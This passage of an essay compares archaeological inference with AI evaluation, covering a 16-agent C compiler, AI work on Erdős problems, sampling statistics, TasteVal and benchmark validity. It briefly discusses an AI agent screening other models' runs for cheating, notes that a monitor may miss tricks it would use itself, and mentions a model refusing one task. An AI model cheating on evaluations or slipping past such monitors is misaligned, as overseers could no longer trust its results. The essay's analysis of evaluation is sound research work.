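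The test also needs a rival that definitely lacks the ability. Moore could be sure he was not planning, but it is harder to be sure that five large language models lack a human-like way of learning, since they might have it too if Centaur did. To address this, Da Pelo and colleagues rely on a scoring grid that compares a system's design with a theory of how people do the task. They find that Centaur meets one of four requirements, which is to keep information available between a choice and its result. It does not have a human-sized limit on memory, adjust its weights as it plays, or explicitly calculate where the rockets lead. Its overall score, which also covers its range of abilities and how well it matches human behaviour, is 0.42 out of 1. Changing the importance of each part by 30 per cent gives totals from 0.32 to 0.51.

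The grid is less convincing than the experiment. A model's design does not rule out step-by-step learning, because the model could keep a running estimate of each alien's generosity in its internal activity without changing its weights. The score also depends on which theory of human learning the researchers choose, much as Wynn's early interpretation of handaxes depended on Piaget's theory. Da Pelo and colleagues scored only Centaur, so the grid does not show that the five rivals lacked what Centaur was supposed to have.

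Their other demonstration concerns brain scans. Centaur's developers had used the model's internal activity to predict the brain activity of people playing the game, and took the success of these predictions as a sign that the model had become more like a brain. Da Pelo and colleagues asked three of the rival models to make up activity levels for 14 brain regions after each choice. The made-up levels correlated with real ones at between 0.86 and 0.93. But the instructions included a sample set of levels, and a model that repeated the sample every time might do well if the same regions tend to be the most active throughout the game. Centaur's developers had predicted each region separately, so repeating a fixed set of levels would not have helped. The demonstration is a good warning about this kind of correlation, but it does little to explain the original result.

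Testing whether a system could have succeeded by a simpler route is useful for evaluating claims about how the system works and for predicting whether it will succeed under new conditions. The test provides no evidence against a claim only that the system can do the task.

### How 16 agents wrote a compiler

Archaeologists reconstruct a production sequence from scars and waste because nobody recorded the work. Software developers usually record their work in a version history that stores every change to the code, so the sequence behind a large program can be much easier to recover than the one behind a stone cleaver.

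*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a good example. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in February 2026 that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for the C language in two weeks. A compiler translates a program people can read into instructions a processor can run. This one has 100,000 lines of code, can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most standard collections. The agents had no internet access and worked through nearly 2,000 sessions, at a total cost of just under $20,000.

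The production sequence shows that the compiler's maker did not need to keep a huge design in mind for weeks, although the finished compiler alone might suggest otherwise. Each session started with no memory of the one before, so an agent had to find its place by reading earlier agents' notes. On average, a session added only about 50 lines to the final program. The plan was mostly in the notes and tests, which were like the sheet of paper that Miller, Galanter and Pribram were willing to count as working memory.

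The sequence also makes it possible to separate what the model did from what it was given.

| Part of the work | What the agents did | What the set-up supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and design | Worked out the details | The goal of compiling Linux and some requirements for the design |
| Dividing the work | Usually took the next obvious problem and claimed it by writing a file | A loop that restarted each agent, and special roles such as removing duplicate code |
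| Writing the code | Wrote the compiler and merged one another's changes | Rust, the programming language, and its standard library |
| Finding mistakes | Ran the tests and fixed the bugs | Test collections, and a check to stop new code from breaking old code |
| Compiling Linux | Repaired the files that failed | An established compiler, GCC, to locate the faulty files |

The last row matters most. Compiling Linux is one enormous task, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a free compiler that people have developed over decades. A new test program compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the agents could narrow down which of the files their compiler had handled was to blame, so each agent could work on a different bug. Without a finished compiler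 to compare against, the agents might have remained stuck, so the project is weaker evidence that they could write the first compiler for a new language.

GCC also did some of the compiler's work. One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage. Their programs for the last steps of turning code into a runnable file still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration video. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with none.

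The model's share of the work was still substantial. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and good tests and a loop were not enough by themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real program. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Lattner thinks AI automates the writing of code and so makes design and judgement more important, which fits the division of labour in the table.

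The waste is also informative. The agents wrote about 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for every line of the finished compiler. If a line of code takes about a dozen tokens, the compiler is less than 1 per cent of what they wrote. The rest was reasoning, notes, commands and code that they later replaced.

This method needs a complete record from somebody willing to publish it. Carlini released the source code with its history and described where the set-up had helped. People may leave their own contribution out of the records they keep. For example, the $20,000 figure does not include Carlini's time, most of which went into designing the tests and the agents' environment. Another limit is that a version history shows what an agent changed and when, but not why.

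### The problems that stayed unsolved

Knappers leave failed pieces beside good ones, which is how archaeologists learned that people at Klipdrift Shelter kept working stone that had cracked in the fire. AI companies can leave failures out of what they publish. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that its ten new results cost about $2,000 to find, or $200 each. A mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. If that is true, and if each failure cost as much as a success, the ten results took about $100,000 of computing, or $10,000 each. The proofs would be just as correct, but $10,000 would be the better estimate of what another result would cost.

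The October release of 722 papers came with a count of 372 full or partial successes in about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used as much, the total was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per success.

A proved result remains valid however many other problems the model fails to solve. The full count of successes and failures matters for forecasts, but a 91 per cent failure rate doesn't show that the model is weak, because these were open problems and some of the statements to be proved may be false.

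Outsiders could learn still more from a model's failures if they knew which problems it failed to solve. A model that solved nearly every problem in one branch of mathematics and none in another might have the same overall success rate as a model that did equally well in both, but we should forecast their future results differently. It also helps when someone other than the developer sets a fixed list of problems, because everyone then knows the number of attempts before seeing any results. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

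OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The three papers are 0.4 per cent of the 722, a figure that includes only errors found within a day. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". The withdrawals also show that one error can invalidate several papers, so the 722 papers should not be counted as separate successes.

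### Thirty tries and three hundred

The number of attempts matters even more when a model tries the same task repeatedly. Suppose it succeeds 1 per cent of the time and each try is independent. The chance that it fails 300 times in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so it has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company that published only that success would be showing a real result from a system that nearly always fails.

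Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same task 30 times and the model fails every time. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the evaluator can therefore say the rate is probably below about 10 per cent. The evaluator can't say it is zero, because a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would fail all 30 tries about 74 per cent of the time.

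| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success, if the true rate is 1% | Highest likely rate, if no try succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

An evaluator with 30 tries and a company with 300 could thus reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making an arithmetic mistake. Which number of tries matters depends on what a success is worth and whether anyone can recognise it. For a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, one success in 300 is valuable, because the program discards the other 299. A patient asking for medical advice gets one answer and usually can't check it.

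The limits in the last column hold only for the prompt and tools that the evaluator used. Thirty failures with one prompt don't rule out success with another, just as thirty empty trenches in one field don't rule out finds in the next. The calculations also require the tries to be independent. If a model makes the same wrong assumption every time, 300 tries may provide little more information than one.

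### Holding everything else fixed

To test whether beginners could work out how to shape a handaxe, Ferar and colleagues had an expert strike the blows. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses almost the same design to study AI research. Improving an AI system involves choosing experiments and programming them, and when one agent does both, it is hard to tell which it is good at. In *TasteVal*, the model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the experimental code. Nobody tells the second agent whether it is working for a person or a model.

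The eight tasks include choosing the training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and must finish within 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits with the same programming agent. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

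The main measure is how much computing someone needs to reach a given score. If the expert takes 40 hours and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of them, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the figure. The comparison is rather unfavourable to the models because it sets the average of a model's six runs against the best of the experts.

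Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing they took. By this measure, the leading models have doubled their performance relative to the experts about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The multiplier, by contrast, has doubled every three months since December 2025. In the same runs, models have quickly become more efficient with experiments while the quality of their final results has improved more slowly, so either trend alone would be a misleading guide to the other.

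Using the same programming agent for everyone doesn't remove its influence. The agent can read the task and the scoring code, so, like Ferar's expert, it has access to the goal and may fill the gaps in a vague request. It also may not help everyone equally. Opus 5.5 comes from the same company and model family as the agent, Opus 4.8, and might describe experiments in a way that the agent follows more easily than a human expert's description. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that a different programming agent could change the multipliers. Repeating the study with agents from two or three other companies would show by how much.

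Isolating an ability also requires defining it clearly. Jaffe and Sherburn call the ability they studied experimental research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something with nearly the same name and got a less favourable result. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to pick the better one in each. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for random guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's figure is about ten percentage points either way, so it may have done hardly better than chance.

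The two results are compatible because "taste" covers several abilities, as Beaman found with working memory. In TasteVal, a model can try an idea, see the score and try again, and its final mark depends on what worked. In TASTE, a model has to judge a proposal nobody has carried out, and its mark depends on whether experts agree. TasteVal is therefore the better guide to how models will do on research with quick, measurable results, while TASTE is the better guide to how they will choose between projects whose value may not be clear for years.

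Researchers can divide up an ability only to a certain extent. A scientist who writes the code may notice something odd in the data and think of a better experiment, and dividing the work between two agents could prevent that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that dividing the work lowered the models' scores on these tasks compared with letting one agent do everything, but this would need checking again for work in which ideas depend more on handling the details.

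### When several lines of evidence count as one

At Barnham, the case for a hearth was strong because magnetism, infrared light and chemical residues all supported it, and each could have misled archaeologists for a different reason. Someone judging an AI can combine its finished outputs, controlled tests and studies of its internal activity in the same way, but only if no single mistake would affect all three.

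Suppose a model with some ability passes each of two tests 90 per cent of the time, and a model without it passes each one 10 per cent of the time. Passing one test multiplies the odds of the ability by 9. If the tests are independent, passing both multiplies the odds by 81. But suppose models without the ability pass only when their training data included the answers, and the answers to both tests were on the same website. A model that had seen one set of answers would have seen the other, so models without the ability would pass both tests 10 per cent of the time. Passing both would then multiply the odds by 0.81/0.10, or about 8, which is no better than passing one.

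Two results that suggest Centaur uses a human-like process may have the same cause. Its developers reported that it predicted people's choices in the space game and that its internal activity helped predict their brain activity in the same game. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that a model and a person may show similar patterns simply because both are responding to the same instructions, rounds and rewards. This could explain both results, so the second adds less support than it seems to.

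The compiler's 99 per cent pass rate is also not fully independent evidence, because the agents used collections of tests to find their mistakes. The rate therefore partly measures how long they kept working. Carlini invited readers to try the compiler on their own C programs. Success on a program that wasn't used in developing the compiler would be better evidence than another pass on a familiar test. Lattner checked the compiler in a third way, by reading its code.

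The same question arises when one AI system checks another. In TasteVal, an agent built on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating in every model's runs, including those of Opus 5.5, and found none in the results that the leading models submitted. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand each case that the agent flagged, which guards against false accusations but not against cheating that the agent overlooked. A model may overlook the tricks it would use itself. By contrast, a proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules to every step, so its verdict is independent of the model even if the same model wrote the proof in a form that Lean could read.

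Evaluators can also depend on the company whose system they are testing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release. METR's staff ran the tests and wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic gave them access for ten working days and could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR states this openly. Its measurements are good evidence, largely independent of Anthropic's own, but the choice of what to include in the summary is less independent.

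Studies of a model's internal activity are the most likely to have different sources of error from tests, but researchers often decide what the activity represents from the text the model was producing at the time. If they then cite the activity to confirm what the text suggested, they are using the same evidence twice. They can avoid this by predicting what will happen when they change the activity. In the study of rhyming couplets, for example, replacing the planned rhyme in Claude's internal activity led it to write a different line. If Claude had not planned the rhyme, the line would not have changed in that way, even if the finished couplet had looked just as good.

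## Which archaeological mistakes recur in judging AI?

Archaeologists have credited objects to the wrong maker, assumed an ability was missing because no objects showing it had been found, and inferred a whole set of abilities from evidence of one. People who judge AI systems have made similar mistakes. AI changes so quickly that later results have often exposed these mistakes within months.

### Ten problems that were not open

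The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search", because it had found a 20-year-old solution to one of the problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke next credited GPT-5 with identifying ten problems that were "listed as open", and that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

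According to Futurism's *Do the Math*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found existing work. Weil deleted the post. In a later post quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus, Bubeck explained that the excitement was about helping researchers navigate existing knowledge, not about AI making discoveries by itself.

The mistake was about who had solved the problems. A correct answer to a supposedly open problem is strong evidence that its author worked it out only if nobody had already solved it. Attributing the Spanish cave paintings to Neanderthals similarly required assuming that no modern humans had been there at the time.

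Some problems marked open on Bloom's list had already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of which mathematicians had solved years before. On Christmas Day 2025, two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333 by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. This case is harder to interpret than the October one because the model produced a proof instead of just pointing to a paper, and we can't tell from the proof alone whether the model worked it out afresh or drew on its training data.

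Such rediscoveries were common. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported using its Gemini model to examine 700 Erdős problems marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about 70 per cent of the problems it settled already had solutions. At that time, a claim that AI had solved an open Erdős problem deserved little trust until somebody had searched the literature.

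A model wrongly credited with ten solutions may still be able to find one. Some commentators overcorrected after the blunder. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, thought it made OpenAI's path to superintelligence look "ever fuzzier". Less than three months later, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. In May 2026, a DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

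The same month, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The evidence that the model found the disproof itself is much better in this case. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so a forgotten disproof was unlikely, and nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof in a companion paper. By the time OpenAI released its 722 papers in October, no one could reasonably doubt that AI could solve open problems.

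### Failing at the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known argument that AI had reached a limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

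The models solved small puzzles but almost always failed above a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Giving them the procedure did not help. Near that size they also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

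The same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that other obstacles in the experiment had been mistaken for failures of reasoning. According to Lawsen, the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The objections were of mixed quality.

| Lawsen's objection | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across | Correct, and Apple's team dropped those puzzles. But the models had mostly failed from three pairs, which takes 11 crossings |
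| Listing every move for a large tower takes more text than a model can produce | True only above 12 or 13 disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255 |
| The same models could write a correct program for 15 disks | True in a few trials, but the program is so well known that a model could have memorised it |

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then removed some of the obstacles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks. In River Crossing, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back each time. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's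 difficulty.

The failures at the Tower of Hanoi were real, but they don't show that the models stopped reasoning at eight disks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up over a long, repetitive task until they cross a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, and two numbers that vary with the model and prompt: a noise rate, *r*, and the number of ways in which the model is likely to go wrong. If there are two such ways, the formula simplifies to:

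accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

The table shows what this predicts for a model with a made-up noise rate of 1/127² (about 0.00006), with each move counted as one unit of length.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 63% |
| 8 | 255 | 22% |
| 9 | 511 | 6% |

Accuracy falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero with three extra disks, even though the noise rate stays the same. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. It also doesn't explain why models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why they failed at short puzzles like River Crossing.

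If small errors are the problem, catching them early should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. For each move, the system made separate calls to a model and chose by vote. The result shows that a system built around a model can carry out a long procedure reliably, but because the prompts supplied the strategy, it doesn't show that the model could have found the procedure. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models working alone, including GPT-5 Pro, still have limits of this kind.

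The broader conclusion has held up less well. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it could not reliably carry out a sequence of steps on its own. By February 2026, a group of 16 agents had written a C compiler, using tests to catch their mistakes and notes to keep track of the work.

### Why failures look so convincing

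Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers are inconsistent in how they apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They question whether a model that succeeds really has the ability, but tend to assume that a model that fails lacks it. Psychologists who study people question both successes and failures, because a student can pass by cheating or fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the imbalance comes from a reasonable wish to avoid treating machines as human.

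One recurring error is "auxiliary oversight", which means assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence, when it may have other causes. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

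Researchers who study animals have made the same error. Voudouris and colleagues describe tests of whether dogs can keep track of a hidden object. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs lacked the ability. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and several other tests now suggest that dogs do have the ability. The way language models receive numbers similarly hinders them in arithmetic.

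Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. An evaluator who had described the problems honestly would have underestimated the model.

If evaluators could blame every failure on some obstacle, no failure would count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. They can test such an explanation by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the model then succeeds. Lampinen's models succeeded once the obstacle was gone. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when it had to give only a few moves at a time, so answer length can't have been the main reason.

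Evaluators can also help too much. Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. A prompt full of hints might similarly let a model succeed without having the ability, so evaluators have to check their prompts for hints.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a success because the model did not work as a person would. They consider a general method of adding a real competence, whether or not people use it.

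### Good at monitoring, poor at serving code

Archaeologists who looked for behavioural modernity treated a list of abilities as a package, so evidence of one seemed to support the others. The same assumption can be badly wrong for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human help have an estimated success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

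The agents were better at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code, where three out of four attempts failed. Someone who had seen them do only one of these tasks, and assumed they would do as well at the other, would have misjudged them. The coding tasks may have been harder for anyone, so the difference does not show that the two tasks use separate abilities.

An overall success rate doesn't solve the problem. In October the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, but these averages depend on the mix of tasks. Agents that succeeded at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of coding tasks would average 74 per cent if nine tasks in ten were monitoring, and 30 per cent if nine in ten were coding.

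AI researchers call such unevenness "jaggedness". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the term to a study Ethan Mollick co-wrote. One of its examples is an AI that sold goods to Anthropic's employees. The AI took payments through an app but sometimes made up the address of its own account, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. A person who could run most of a shop would rarely make such mistakes, so experience with people is a poor guide to which abilities go together in an AI.

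*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how uneven a model's abilities are and publishing the resulting profile. Killin similarly advises archaeologists to name the specific ability they mean instead of asking whether people were modern.

### Tests that measure something else

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks and a scoring method, often labeled as a test of an ability such as reasoning. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An evaluator needs a bridging theory to infer an ability from a score, just as an archaeologist needs one to infer planning from a handaxe.

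Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well researchers had supported this step. They narrowed down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a standard set of questions about the papers.

| What the reviewers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
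| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of papers gave one |
| Wide agreement on that definition | 52.2% of the definitions had it; 47.8% were contested |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it names | 53.4% of papers |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% of papers |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% of papers |

A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. Two reviewers who read the same paper also agreed only moderately. But some design choices clearly weaken the link between score and ability. For example, exams meant to be taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam is a poor guide to how it will handle larger numbers.

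Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks of the same ability should rank the models in a similar order, and more similarly than two benchmarks of different abilities. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings often matched as closely across abilities as within one. Safety benchmarks with the same label often matched only weakly. That could mean some are invalid, or that a word like "bias" covers several things, as "working memory" does.

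A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, but this doesn't show that abilities come as a package. It only shows that the same models tend to rank higher across benchmarks. If one model succeeds at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of coding tasks, and another at 60 and 10 per cent, the first is better at both but still fails at most of the coding.

The most worrying case is BBQ, a test whose accuracy score is supposed to measure bias. Desai and colleagues found that this score ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. A company might therefore raise its score by making a model better at reasoning without making it less biased, and BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. As with Wynn's handaxes and Piaget's stages, the observations remain sound when the bridging theory fails. The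 model did answer the questions correctly, but its answers may not be evidence of fairness.

### Changing what counts

Early in 2026, solving an Erdős problem became an informal test of AI's mathematical ability. AI systems passed it, and by September the research group Epoch AI had set a harder one. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that many Erdős problems had attracted little attention and proved easy once somebody made a modest effort. Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose open problems that were both important and difficult, and he selected 68 of about 650.

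Such changes are reasonable when somebody finds a simpler route to a result, because the result no longer shows what people thought it did. Archaeologists had good reason to stop treating birch tar as evidence of a sealed chamber once Schmidt's team had made it beside a stone. But critics need independent evidence of the simpler route. Otherwise, they could call any problem easy because an AI had solved it, and no success would ever count. The forgotten solutions to Erdős problems were independent evidence that some of the problems labelled "open" were easier than the label suggested.

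The new standard also has to apply to every maker. If a problem was easy, a person who solved it deserves less credit too. Blessing complained that, when judging ornaments, archaeologists accepted a kind of evidence from *Homo sapiens* that they rejected from Neanderthals.

Epoch AI guarded against further changes by setting the rules in advance. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. Of the first five models, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two. It reached a total of five in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, at an overall cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI reported these results but left the benchmark score at 3 per cent.

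That score fairly measures progress on the remaining problems, but it understates how many important Erdős problems AI has solved, because the list includes only those still open in August 2026. Bloom estimated that AI had already solved three to five others of similar importance. Adding these to Astra's five gives 8 to 10 out of 71 to 73, or 11 to 14 per cent, although this combines several systems and budgets. The Lean requirement is another obstacle. The unit-distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean.

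### What the mistakes cost

Some of these mistakes usually make an AI system look more capable than it is, and others make it look less capable. The harm depends on what people use the estimate to decide.

| Mistake | Usual effect | Possible cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a model with other people's work | Overrates it | Regulators prepare for the wrong danger, and the public ignores the next warning |
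| Taking a failure for an inability | Underrates it | A company releases a dangerous model without safeguards |
| Inferring a package from one ability | Either | A company trusts an agent with work it can't do, or thinks it harmless because it is clumsy at something else |
| Trusting the name of a test | Either | A good score hides a bias or danger that nobody measured |
| Raising a criterion because a model has met it | Underrates it | A warning threshold never takes effect |

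Overrating an AI system's abilities is not always safer than underrating them. If a company uses one AI to watch another for dangerous behaviour and overrates the one watching, it could miss that behaviour.

An invented example shows how much the interpretation of a failure can matter. Two evaluators each think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model could help someone carry out a serious attack. If it could, releasing it without safeguards would do an expected $1 billion of damage. Safeguards would cost $30 million. The model fails a test that any model without the ability would fail. The first evaluator assumes that a capable model would fail this test only 10 per cent of the time, so the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.1 per cent. The expected damage is then $11 million, so the safeguards seem too expensive.

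The second evaluator thinks an awkward prompt would make even a capable model fail half the time. On that assumption, the chance of danger falls only to 5.3 per cent, the expected damage is $53 million, and the safeguards are worth buying. The evaluators could settle their disagreement by giving the same test to models already known to have the ability and counting how often they fail.
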